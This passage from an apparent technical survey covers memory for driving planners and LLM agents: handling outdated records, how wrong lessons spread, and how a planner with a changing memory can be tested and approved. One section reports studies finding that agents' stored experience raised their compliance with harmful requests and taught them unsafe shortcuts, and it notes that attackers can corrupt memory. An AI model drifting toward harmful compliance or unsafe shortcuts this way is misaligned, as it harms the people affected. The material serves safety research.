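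The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that a robot using DynaMem, a spatial memory that updates itself from new observations, successfully picked up and put down objects in changing surroundings 70% of the time, compared with 30% for a robot with a fixed memory. DynaMem removes objects from its map when depth measurements show that the space they occupied is now empty. The two robots may differ in other ways too, so the updates may not account for the whole gap.

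No one seems to have published a test of a driving planner that retrieves outdated scenarios, such as those recorded before roadworks or a rule change. The closest driving evidence comes from systems that combine an old map with camera images to draw a new one. *NavMapFusion* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly deleted lines from the old map. With more than 70% of the lines missing, the system drew a worse map than with no old map. Training it with some lines missing made it more robust, and deleting 10% worked best overall. Peng et al. (2025), in *Uni-PrevPredMap*, similarly trained their network both with and without a stored map.

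Training a planner on some outdated records might help it in the same way, but an old scenario could do more damage than an incomplete map because it supplies a wrong action instead of omitting information. To test this properly, researchers could pair recordings made before and after a real change, put only the older ones in the planner's memory, and run it in a simulation of the new layout. Lambert and Hays's collection would be a good starting point because it includes more than 200 drives on which the road no longer matched the map.

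### Discounting by age

The simplest remedy is to reduce a record's score as it gets older:

score = similarity × 2^(−age / half-life)

With a half-life of one year, a record loses half its score every year. Suppose the record of the crossroads with four stop signs is two years old and has a similarity of 0.95 to the present scene. Its score is 0.95 × 2⁻² = 0.24. A one-month-old record of a similar crossroads with the new layout has a similarity of only 0.80 but scores 0.80 × 2^(−1/12) = 0.76, so the search correctly returns the newer record.

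Now suppose the two-year-old record comes from the last heavy snowfall and shows a driver slowing well before a bend. The one-month-old record shows the same bend on a dry day, and it is now snowing again. If the similarities are still 0.95 and 0.80, the scores are again 0.24 and 0.76, so the planner gets the dry-road record. Changing the half-life can't solve this, because the newer record scores higher in both cases if the half-life is below about 7.7 years, and the older one does if it is longer. The formula uses only similarity and age, which are identical in the two cases, so it ranks the records the same way whether the older lesson is outdated or still valid.

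The discount also does almost nothing to account for recent changes. If roadworks began this morning, a week-old record showing the lane open will have lost only 1.3% of its score.

Different half-lives for different kinds of record would help. If lessons about snow had a half-life of 20 years, the old record would score 0.89, and the dry-road record could score at most 0.80. *EvolveMem* (2026) describes a memory for software agents whose half-life can vary with the type of question or be switched off. *Caching for the Future* (2026) tested different rates of decay for different types of entry. Removing these rates changed average accuracy by no more than 1.3 percentage points, but the paper's measure of generalization fell from 10.8 to 1.9.

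*FadeMem* (2026) slows the decay of important memories and strengthens a memory each time the agent uses it. The slower decay could protect the snow record, but strengthening through use would favour records of ordinary driving, because a planner rarely needs its records of rare scenarios.

One record can also contain both a lasting lesson and an outdated one. A drive through the crossroads in snow, recorded before the signs came down, is still a good guide to braking but is misleading about who goes first. A single discount would apply to both lessons, so the memory would need to store them separately to discount only the outdated one.

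The discount only reorders the records, so the planner may still read the lower-ranked ones. In Murshed's test, choosing the newer of the two closest matches raised the share of questions with a current fact in first place from 46% to 93%. But when one language model answered from the top five results, its accuracy fell from 56% to 33%, because the outdated facts were still among them. Showing the date of each fact raised its accuracy to 96%. Correct dates are therefore very useful, although Hu and Ramachandran's results show that an incorrect one can be badly misleading.

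### Expiry dates and conditions of validity

An expiry date suits a record when people know in advance how long it will apply. If a lane is due to reopen on 30 June, the record of driving around the roadworks can expire that day. Roadworks often overrun, though, so the planner should still check for cones on 1 July. The older record of the open lane becomes useful again once the work is finished, so suspending it is better than deleting it.

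New priority rules are rarely announced years ahead, so most records can't be given a meaningful expiry date. It is more flexible to state the conditions under which a record is valid. The crossroads record could be valid only while all four roads have stop signs, and the hard-braking record only while the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A separate program could check these conditions against current camera detections and the car's brake tests before the planner receives the record. However, someone has to foresee which conditions matter, and they might list the stop signs but forget the speed limit on the main road.

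Xiong and colleagues' system, TRACE, uses both ideas for an agent that rejoins a team after the others have changed the plan. It stores each memory with the period for which it is valid and links to the facts it depends on. In one set of tests, TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the memories that were still valid and rejected more than 98% of those that were not. But it had no consistent advantage in tests where new information explicitly replaced old information. If a city announces a new road layout and its exact location, for example, replacing the affected records may be enough.

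The search must also use the labels. Murshed tested Graphiti, a memory system that labels superseded facts as invalid but ignores those labels in its default search. The default search ranked the current fact first only 35% of the time, compared with 83% for a search that favoured facts that were still valid.

### Checking the road and revising related records

Live sensor data can reveal changes that nobody has reported. Lambert and Hays trained networks to decide whether a stored map still matches camera images and laser scans. Real changes are rare, so they created most of the training examples by altering correct maps. The networks could detect real changes, but performed noticeably worse on them than on the artificial ones.

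A sensor check works best when the change is visible. It could detect that the main road has no stop signs, unless a lorry is blocking the view, but it can't detect a change in the law that leaves the road looking the same. The car may also choose its approach speed before it is close enough to read the signs. An onboard check can therefore supplement reports from highway authorities but can't replace them.

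A single change may affect many records. Suppose a city makes a street one-way. Records of driving along it in the other direction, or turning that way onto it from side roads, are now wrong. Records from the next street may be out of date too, because more traffic now uses it. If each car checks only the record it retrieves, the other outdated records stay in the memory and can later cause another car to plan badly.

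Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a memory that looks for such connections. When new information arrives, it searches for older entries that the change might affect and uses a language model to keep, retire or replace each one, or mark it as uncertain. With GPT-4o mini, this raised the score on their 1,200 questions from 8.7% to 68.0%. The improvement was greatest on questions with a false assumption. On open requests, such as the one for a commuting plan, CUPMem scored only 32% on the easier scenarios and 43% on the harder ones. Removing an outdated fact is therefore easier than getting a model to plan well with the new one.

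Revising memory takes a lot of computing. On the harder scenarios, Xiong and colleagues found that CUPMem scored 80.6% using about 2 million tokens per episode, while TRACE scored 58.9% using about 500,000. Such revision would be far too slow during a driving decision, but engineers could revise a fleet's memory offline.

Careless revision can also destroy good records. Murshed tested ERASE, a method in which a language model compares each new statement with the five closest stored facts and can rewrite or delete them. With one model, ERASE ranked the current fact first in the search results 95% of the time. A smaller model deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention, and for 13% of the facts, no version appeared in the results.

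On roads, the new information may itself be wrong. *RTMap* (2025) describes a system in which many cars detect changes such as construction zones and update a shared map. Engineers could use the same reports to decide which driving records to review. But if one car misses a stop sign behind a parked van and the system immediately retires every record that depends on the sign, the whole fleet loses good examples. Waiting for a second car to confirm the change would prevent many such mistakes, but outdated records would stay in use a little longer. Suspended records are also easy to restore if the first report is false.

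## How do wrong lessons enter the memory and spread?

A planner that stores its own experience can also store its own mistakes. These entries are wrong from the start, unlike outdated entries, which were correct when the planner stored them. The planner may then copy a mistake in later situations and save the results as new examples. Most of the evidence comes from language-model agents in software and simulated households, but one study includes a driving planner, tested in open loop.

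### How a mistake gets into the memory

Some mistakes turn out well by luck. Suppose a car at the dark junction pulls out too close to an approaching van, and the van's driver brakes just in time. With no collision, the planner may record a successful crossing. DiLu could make this error because it saves key moments from any drive that ends without a collision or other hazard, and a near miss may not count as a hazard.

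Software agents have the same problem when they count any procedure that runs to the end as a success. *DeepEye* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis system that automatically archives workflows that execute successfully and retrieves them as examples for later requests. A workflow could run without an error message and still add up the wrong column of a sales table. Experts can also save workflows they have refined by hand, which should be more reliable.

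A label of success or failure applies to a whole run, so it doesn't identify the action that caused the outcome. If DiLu crashes after 25 seconds, it has made about 25 decisions. Suppose the car sped up at 18 seconds, changed lane at 22 and braked at 24. The right lesson could be to drive more slowly, stay in lane or brake earlier. A planner that stored the wrong lesson might avoid safe lane changes in future and still drive too fast.

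DiLu leaves this diagnosis to a language model, and Wen and colleagues don't describe replaying the drive with the corrected decision to see whether it prevents the crash. The corrections seem to help on average. The six corrected mistakes alone raised DiLu's median run from 10 seconds to 21.5 seconds, although one or two of them could still have been wrong.

Agents can also learn wrong lessons from successes. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* gives an example from a simulated household, where the task is to look at an object under a desk lamp. In one successful run, the lamp was already on and a pencil lay beside it, but the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil. From this and other successes, the memory system ExpeL wrote a rule that the object could be in the agent's hand or on the surface by the lamp. An agent with this rule switched on the lamp beside a vase, declared the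 task complete and failed, though it had solved the same task without the rule.

A shared memory can pass a wrong lesson to agents that never made the mistake themselves. In *Agent KB*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write lessons from successful and failed runs, then shared them with agents built with different software. On 165 general-assistant tasks, agents solved 75.15% with the automatically written lessons and 76.97% with handmade ones, a difference of three tasks. Automatic lessons can therefore be nearly as good as handmade ones on average, even if some are wrong.

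### Tracing failures to stored lessons

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, which presents the memory system WikiTrace, has the most detailed count of such failures. Agents attempted eight sets of tasks, including housework, science experiments, customer service and everyday jobs in apps. Across five memory methods, there were 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three of its runs without memory.

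A language model compared each failed run with a successful run without memory. It found the first divergence that led to the failure and judged whether a stored item was responsible. It attributed the failure to the memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to the item, or if the agent's actions followed the item and departed from the successful run.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
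| The item was wrong | 70 | The rule about the lamp |
| The item was right but didn't cover this task | 41 | A rule about answering text messages led an agent to send a reply nobody had asked for |
| The agent misused a valid item | 45 | From a rule that items in an order can change only once, an agent inferred that the address could change repeatedly |
| The agent missed a better item | 28 | An agent ignored a rule to read every page of a list and overlooked one contact |
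| No link to the memory | 171 | An agent topped up a payment account, which no item had suggested |

In total, 184 failures (52%) were traced to a stored item. Wrong items were the largest group but accounted for only 70 of the 184, so most of these failures would still have happened if the memory had contained nothing false.

How often wrong lessons cause failures seems to depend on the kind of lesson. ExpeL writes general rules, while another method, AWM, stores procedures taken from the runs. Both learned only from successful runs in this study, but wrong items in memory caused 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures and only 2 of AWM's 68. Procedures may be safer because they record what worked without having to explain why. However, AWM's agents still applied procedures to the wrong tasks or misused them in 24 cases.

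The 52% is an estimate, because the judge could only work from what the agents wrote and did. An agent may follow an item without mentioning it, or mention one that made no difference. The 171 failures with no link may have had causes other than memory, since agents that generate text partly at random sometimes fail tasks they can usually do.

### Gain, regression and chance

An average score combines two effects that matter separately for safety. Gain is the share of tasks failed without memory that the agent solves with it. Regression is the share of tasks solved without memory that it fails with it:

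gain = P(success with memory | failure without memory)

regression = P(failure with memory | success without memory)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a planner without memory handles 80 of 100 junctions safely. With memory, it handles 12 of the other 20 safely but fails at 8 of the original 80. Its overall score rises from 80 to 84, with a gain of 60% (12 of 20) and a regression of 10% (8 of 80). An operator would want to know about the eight junctions that the planner handled safely before it had memory.

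WikiTrace is meant to reduce regression by linking each lesson to a summary of why the original run succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that run. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, or when one of its own actions fails. WikiTrace was compared with giving the agent the same lessons without the sources or the instructions to consult them.

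| Version | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% when run again |
| Lessons without sources | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

Most of the improvement in the score came from the lessons themselves, which added 7.5 points. The links and instructions added another 3.2.

The 9.7% shows how much regression can occur by chance. The developers counted a task as solved without memory if the agent succeeded in at least two of three runs. When they ran the agent three more times, still without memory, it failed 9.7% of these tasks on average. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of completing each of 100 tasks will succeed at least twice in three tries on about 97 of them, but it will still fail about 10% of those in a new run.

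A regression of 9% would therefore be poor evidence that a memory does harm. WikiTrace's 4.5% is well below the chance level, so its memory seems to have made agents more reliable at tasks they could usually do. The memory could still have caused a few failures while preventing a larger number that would have happened by chance.

Chance affects both versions that use lessons, so comparing them with each other is a better test of the links. Across all eight sets, agents had solved 649 tasks without memory. In an average trial, they failed 39 of these with the lessons alone and 26 when the links were added. The judge also attributed fewer failures to wrong lessons or lessons used outside their scope, with the number falling from 26 to 13.

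In three of the simulated worlds, agents consulted the sources in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. The links seemed most useful after a blocked attempt, when agents that looked for a specific fact in an old run scored 17.3 points higher than agents with only the lessons. But the agents chose when to look, so these runs may have differed in other ways.

In crafting and science tasks, agents scored higher with lessons drawn only from failed runs than with lessons drawn only from successful ones, and highest with both. But without the links, lessons from failures alone also produced the highest regression rates, 9.3% on crafting and 9.4% on science. The links reduced these rates to 7.1% and 8.9%. Discarding every failed run would therefore lose useful information, but explanations of failure deserve more suspicion.

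### How mistakes spread through copying

WikiTrace's agents never added to the memory during the test, so a mistake couldn't pass from one task to the next. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that save new experiences as they work. They found that the more closely a stored task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error.

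One of the agents was Agent-Driver, a language-model planner for driving. It started with 180 examples from nuScenes and planned paths for another 2,000 recorded scenarios, retrieving one example for each. A plan counted as a success if its average distance from the human driver's path was below 2.5 metres. The other agents answered questions about health records and identified attacks on computer networks.

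The researchers compared four policies: adding nothing to the initial memory, storing every result, storing only those that a language model approved, and storing only those that passed a comparison with the correct answer. The last policy stood in for a careful human reviewer.

| What the agent added | Driving success | Health-record accuracy | Network-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.53% | 16.89% | 60.25% |
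| Everything | 32.48% | 13.04% | 60.00% |
| Results a language model approved | 37.03% | 31.35% | 60.67% |
| Results that matched the correct answer | 50.94% | 38.86% | 63.33% |

For driving, the planner succeeded in about 160 fewer of the 2,000 scenarios when it stored everything than when it learned nothing new, while with the strict check it succeeded in about 210 more. The two checks left the planner with memories of almost the same size, 1,161 and 1,178 entries, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference between their results. The language model approved the wrong examples; it was instructed to check only whether a path generally led towards the goal, stayed on the drivable area and avoided collisions.

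To test whether stored errors caused the decline, Xiong, Lin and colleagues kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the planner's old paths with the human drivers' paths. Performance improved immediately. The gap between the two versions then widened over time when the planner stored everything or only what the language model approved, as we would expect if errors passed from one plan to the next. With the strict check, the gap eventually closed.

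The strict check had an advantage because it selected plans by the same standard the researchers used for scoring. A safe path could count as an error if it differed from the human's. The 2,000 scenarios also come from a collection with few separate drives, so the memory probably contained other moments from the same drive. That would make copying unusually effective.

A simple calculation shows how copying can multiply mistakes. Assume that 5% of new entries are wrong for fresh reasons, and that whenever the planner retrieves a wrong example, it copies the mistake 60% of the time and stores the result. If each batch of entries serves as the examples for the next,

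next wrong share = 0.05 + 0.6 × current wrong share

If the memory starts with no errors, 5% of the entries in the first batch are wrong, followed by 8%, 9.8% and 10.9% in the next three. The share levels off at 0.05 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5%. Each new mistake is eventually copied 1.5 times on average. If the planner copied mistakes 90% of the time, half of the entries would end up wrong.

These rates are assumptions, and real ones would vary between scenarios. A wrong record of ordinary motorway driving could spread quickly because the planner retrieves similar records all the time. A wrong record of a junction with its traffic lights out might produce no copies for years, then affect many cars during a power cut.

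### When harmless experience leads to unsafe behaviour

An entry can also be correct for its own task but make the agent less safe on others. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often seven language models carried out harmful requests after being given a memory of harmless tasks. The rate rose for every model in all three tests, two involving websites and other software and one set in a simulated household. On one of the web tests, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the household test, GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0%.

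With a memory that grew as it worked, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful web requests. With extra instructions of the same length in place of the retrieved experience, the rate was 38%, almost the same as without memory, so longer prompts didn't account for the increase. Retrieving more entries also made behaviour less safe, even though each entry was harmless.

This is likely because the records show agents completing tasks and rarely show them refusing. But part of the increase comes from greater competence rather than less caution. In 26.5% of the household cases where memory turned GPT-4o's response from safe to unsafe, the change happened mainly because the records helped the model produce the required format. Its earlier failure to carry out those harmful requests was accidental.

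*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar effect when agents refined their stored skills using feedback from harmless tasks. Their performance on such tasks improved by 9.6 percentage points on average, but they also became more likely to carry out harmful requests. The researchers selected the revised skills only for success on harmless tasks, which would not have revealed this change.

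An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its successes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), agents with records of past successes and failures sometimes relied on simple habits associated with success, even when the result was unsafe. Without memory, the models gave no unsafe responses in the same test. A driverless taxi could similarly learn to pull out into small gaps if its records counted a quick trip as a success.

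Unsafe methods that an agent learns in one task can carry over to later ones. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mix of malicious and harmless tasks and let them save what they learned as reusable skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method stored unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm reappeared during harmless tasks in a new session. A safeguard reduced the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, with almost no loss of usefulness. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) shows that an attacker can also corrupt an agent's memory of past experience.

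When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added records of agents refusing harmful requests to the agents' memory, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks. A driving memory built from completed journeys could have the same imbalance, with thousands of records of crossing a junction and few of waiting or asking for help. Adding records of waiting might make the car safer at a dark junction but also more likely to stop needlessly at an ordinary one. None of these studies tested a driving planner, so the size of the effect on driving is unknown.

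### Checking entries, deleting them and linking them to their sources

Checking entries before storing them can stop a mistake before the planner copies it. In the feedback calculation, if a check rejects half of all wrong entries and keeps all the right ones, the share of wrong entries settles at about 3.8% instead of 12.5%. The share falls by more than half because each rejected mistake would also have produced copies. If the check catches half of the fresh mistakes but none of the copies, the share settles at about 6.7%. A checker could miss the copies if it is a language model that is given the memory's existing examples and classifies a common mistake as normal practice.

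Engineers could test an apparent driving success by replaying it in simulation with slightly different traffic. Suppose the van's driver would brake in time in 80% of replays. The chance of at least one crash in ten replays is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the test would probably show that the crossing was lucky. Engineers could also test the diagnosis of a crash by replaying the crash with the proposed correction. Both tests depend on realistic simulated drivers, since the lucky crossing would pass every time if they always braked.

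Deleting entries from memory can remove mistakes that pass the first check. Xiong, Lin and colleagues deleted an entry if the agent had retrieved it several times and the results were poor on average. With the strict evaluator, deletion raised driving success slightly, from 50.94% to 51.81%, and reduced the memory from 1,178 entries to 846. Health-record accuracy rose from 38.89% to 42.65%. With the language model as evaluator, deletion reduced driving success from 37.04% to 34.02% and network-attack accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%. A poor evaluator can therefore lead the agent to store bad entries and delete good ones.

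Deletion is also slow to help with rare scenarios. The driving planner could delete an entry for poor results only after retrieving it at least five times. For a record of a dark junction, that might mean five bad crossings. Deleting rarely retrieved entries is quicker, and in the driving test it shrank the memory to 467 entries without reducing success. But it would also tend to delete records of rare scenarios.

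Source links keep doubtful entries in memory but let the agent question them. This suits lessons that are right only in some situations, which neither storing nor deleting handles well. WikiTrace cost only 1.17 times as much per task as using the lessons alone. But the links alone don't verify anything, and the linked summary may contain the same wrong diagnosis as the lesson. Reading old runs would also be too slow for most driving decisions, so engineers would probably have to use the links offline.

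Links could be especially useful for finding copies of a wrong entry. With the assumed numbers, deleting the entry after it has spread would leave an average of 1.5 copies behind. If each new entry also listed the examples the planner had retrieved for that decision, engineers could trace the original mistake to every entry it might have influenced. WikiTrace doesn't need such lists because all its lessons come from runs without memory. Nobody has yet tested whether such lists would slow the spread of mistakes in a driving planner.

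## How can a planner with a changing memory be tested and approved?

A planner that passes its tests on Monday may drive differently on Tuesday with the same weights, because a new record entered its memory overnight. That record, which Monday's tests did not cover, could be a careful drive through a dark junction or a lucky near miss that the planner saved as a success. Researchers have published little on how to check such changes in driving, so the available methods rest mainly on mathematics and general engineering practice. Regulators are still working out how to handle these changes.

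### What a test result applies to

Engineers need to record everything that determines the plan, which is more than the weights:

a = π_θ(s, R(s; φ, c, M_v))

Here φ is the embedding network, c is the search settings, such as the number of examples and any similarity threshold, and M_v is version v of the memory. A test result applies only to the combination of θ, φ, c and v that was tested. For a language-model planner, the combination also includes the prompt instructions and the exact model. DiLu accessed its model over the internet, so the supplier could have replaced the model without any change to DiLu itself.

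The simplest way to keep track of the memory is to number each release and never edit it afterwards. A car can check that it has the version engineers tested by using a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character in the file produces a different code.

If a search method discounts lessons about roadworks faster than lessons about snow as they age, its ranking can change from one day to the next while the records stay the same, so a test has to fix the date as well as the version of the records. MemRL updates its estimate of a memory's usefulness after the agent uses it, so those estimates need version numbers too.

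Planners that write their own memory entries are the hardest to test and approve. If 1,000 cars each save one record a day and start using it immediately, the operator has 1,000 different, untested planners by the evening. The cars could instead save records to a holding area that the planner can't search, and engineers could merge the good ones into the next release. The cars would then lose the ability to learn within minutes, which was part of the appeal.

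### Which scenarios can one new entry affect?

Retesting everything after each new record would remove much of the advantage over retraining. Fortunately, engineers can often calculate which scenarios a record can affect. Suppose the planner uses exact search with a fixed embedding network and retrieves the k closest records. For a scenario q, let r_k(q) be the distance to the k-th closest record now in the memory. A new entry e changes what the search returns only if

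d(q, e) < r_k(q)

If e is farther away than the k-th closest record, the same k records are still the closest, so the planner receives exactly the same input as before. If e is closer, it replaces the k-th record.

In the embedding based on looks, the green-light record is at (3, 4) and the country crossroads is at (5, 0), and the planner retrieves one example. Engineers add a record at (4, 2) of a driver stopping at another dark junction, then compare distances for four scenarios from the fleet's logs.

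| Logged scenario | Embedding | Distance to present match | Distance to new record | Replay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark junction | (4, 3) | 1.41 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Green light in low sun | (3, 2) | 2.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Green light at noon | (3, 5) | 1.00 | 3.16 | No |
| Crossroads with stop signs | (6, 0) | 1.00 | 2.83 | No |

The engineers wanted the first change, but the second is a side effect. When low sun washes out a green light, the planner will now retrieve a record of a driver stopping, and it may brake in front of moving traffic. Engineers who tested the new record only at dark junctions would miss this.

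The calculation requires one distance per logged scenario, so it takes little compute even for millions of scenarios. It also works for a batch of new records, because a scenario needs replaying only if at least one new record is closer to it than its current k-th match. Deleting or correcting a record affects only the scenarios that currently retrieve it.

If the new record, the stored ones and the logged scenarios all come from the same kind of driving, the chance that the new record is among the k closest to a given scenario is k/(N + 1), where N is the number already stored. With 10,000 stored records and two examples per search, that is about 1 in 5,000, so engineers would have to replay around 200 of every million logged scenarios. Individual records can differ greatly from this average. Miloš Radovanović and colleagues showed in 2010 that when embeddings contain many numbers, a few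 points tend to become "hubs", which are among the nearest neighbours of very many others.

The guarantee applies to one decision at a time. Once a plan changes, the car reaches a different position and may retrieve different records, so engineers have to simulate the rest of the drive. They also can't use the logs to find affected scenarios that no car has encountered yet.

### What breaks the guarantee

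With approximate search, adding a record can change the results for unrelated scenarios. An HNSW index links the new record to its neighbours, and a search for an unrelated scenario may pass through it and return different records. Engineers can check for this by searching the old and new indexes for every logged scenario and comparing the results. At the 10 milliseconds per search that Chang and colleagues reported, searching both indexes for a million scenarios would take about five and a half hours on one machine. This finds the changes for logged scenarios but doesn't guarantee that results for other scenarios stay the same.

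A new embedding network moves every key, so none of the earlier distances apply and the planner needs a full retest.

LiloDriver, by Yao and colleagues, also breaks the guarantee because it updates its clusters as new scenarios arrive, and one scenario that falls between two clusters can merge them. If one cluster held quiet streets with cautious settings and the other held wide roads with brisk settings, the search for settings would then pick one compromise for both kinds of road.

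A change to a written lesson can spread just as widely. Suppose a language model has condensed 50 drives into one rule about unlit signals, and a 51st drive leads it to reword the rule. The new wording reaches every scenario for which the planner retrieves that rule. If the planner puts all its rules in every prompt, the new wording reaches every scenario.

### What a clean replay proves

Once engineers know which scenarios to replay, they have to decide how many runs are enough. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test:

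p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a planner completes 300 runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, but only for the mix of scenarios from which they drew the runs.

| Test | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 different scenarios | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 different scenarios | 1 | 1.6% |
| 10 scenarios, repeated 30 times each | 0 | Up to 26% |
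| The 3 dark junctions among 300 scenarios | 0 | 63% at dark junctions |

The third limit assumes that repeating a scenario adds no information, which is roughly true if the simulator behaves the same way each time. The last limit matters most for rare scenarios, because a test set that mirrors ordinary driving contains very few of them.

A limit of 1% is also weak for a large fleet. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage, so a 1% failure rate would have meant about 70 failures. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 7,000 would take about 21,000 runs without a failure.

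Repeated testing weakens the result further. A version of the memory with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 runs without a failure. If engineers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The problem is worse if they reuse the same 300 scenarios and add a record for each failure, since the planner may then retrieve records written for the scenarios it is being tested on. They need to keep some scenarios hidden until the final check.

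The distance calculation reduces the number of test runs needed, because engineers can test only the drives an update can affect. Suppose an update can affect 1 drive in 1,000, and 300 simulated runs drawn from those drives produce no failures. The update then raises the overall failure rate by at most 1% of 0.1%, or 1 in 100,000. Showing a rate that low on unselected drives would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. Engineers could also run the old and new versions in the same affected scenarios to count improvements and regressions separately. All of this assumes that the simulator is realistic.

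### Checks that don't use the memory

Replay can't cover scenarios that nobody has recorded, so a car also needs limits that hold whatever the memory contains. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, proposed a set of such limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum gap:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

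Here v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates at rate a during that time and then brakes at only b, while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared and B is 8. If the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 11 metres. A program could reject any plan that breaks this rule, regardless of which example the planner had retrieved.

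If worn brakes reduce b to 5, the gap should be 17 metres. A check that still assumed 7 would approve a gap six metres too short, so the limits can go out of date just as records do. The check also depends on the car's perception, because it won't require a gap from a lorry that the cameras miss. A safe distance also doesn't determine whose turn it is at a dark junction. Under RSS, a driver should not insist on the right of way when another driver fails to give it. This helps to prevent a crash but could leave a cautious car waiting for a long time.

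A check counts as independent only if the memory can't change it, which rules out LiloDriver's braking threshold.

When a plan fails the check, a rule-based fallback can take over. Lui Sha described the general design in 2001, in which a simple, well-tested controller replaces a complex one while the simple one can still recover the system. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would have to switch at least 14 metres before the obstacle, even with good brakes.

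Where the car then stops is a separate problem. UN documents call the end of a fallback a mitigated risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarizes regulatory papers, describes a Canadian proposal that gives the car's lane, the shoulder and a parking spot as examples of where it might stop. The experts postponed the question of collisions that the chosen stopping place may have contributed to, which matters for cars that stall in the middle of a junction.

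Operators can also limit the harm by releasing a new memory to a few cars first, then to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This works well for common problems but can miss rare ones. Suppose 20 cars try the new memory for a week, and each car meets a dark signal once every 1,000 days on average. There is only about a 13% chance that any of the cars will meet a dark signal that week, so a week without problems is almost no evidence that the cars can handle one safely.

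Near misses give earlier warning than crashes because there are more of them. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes research presented by the European Commission on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, a measure based on following distance would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. Such a measure may be less useful for detecting mistakes about whose turn it is to go.

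If the new memory performs badly, the operator can roll back to the previous version. Each car should keep that version on board, since the mobile network may be down when the fleet needs it. Any records the planner wrote while using the bad memory will remain after the rollback unless the operator removes them too.

### The vehicle rules in late 2026

In most countries outside North America, an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and the manufacturer then builds every car to match. *Towards AI-Driven Automated Driving Systems_Homologations Perspective* argues that this static approach is becoming inadequate for systems that keep learning.

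The UN rules for automated driving are not yet in force. A UN forum voted for them on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the countries in the agreement six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the draft will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or choose to delay.

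A companion text, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a separate agreement that includes the United States. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), its main requirements for manufacturers are a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and monitoring after release. Manufacturers must also write a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system can drive safely. The law firm Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. A manufacturer would therefore have to justify the number of replays it chose, whether 300 or 300,000.

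The same approach leaves room for a changing memory but gives little guidance on one. By early 2021, UN experts had raised continuous learning in individual vehicles, rather than whole fleets, as an unresolved issue, according to a GlobalAutoRegs summary. The work list for the next phase still includes "software parameter adaptation" and "system updates and thresholds", with draft proposals due by January 2029. A separate UN group on AI in vehicles is to submit a formal document in June 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

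In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed approving a manufacturer's process for managing AI, including how it controls changes, so that authorities would not have to reapprove a model after each update. This would suit a planner whose memory changes every week. But no outsider would have to test any particular version, so the quality of the manufacturer's own replays would matter even more.

American regulators don't approve vehicle types in advance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to accept comments until at least July 31, 2027.

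### Is a memory entry a software change?

Vehicle makers already have to manage software updates under *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021). It defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of digital data and instructions, and an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including changes to configuration parameters. The regulation doesn't mention memories of past scenarios, so how it applies to them is open to interpretation.

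A stored scenario is digital data, and a numbered memory release that a manufacturer sends to its fleet looks very much like a software update package. If it counts as one, the manufacturer would have to identify the version and assess its effects before release. Not every update would need a new approval, because the manufacturer assesses whether each one affects the existing approval or requires an extension, as the software company itemis explains. The distance calculation could support a claim that a small update has very little effect, but no authority seems to have ruled on such an argument.

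New data matters for approval if it can alter the characteristics that the authority approved. A record that can make the car stop or cross a junction can clearly do this. A list of new restaurants in a navigation system is also digital data, but nobody would expect the manufacturer to reassess the car's driving because of it.

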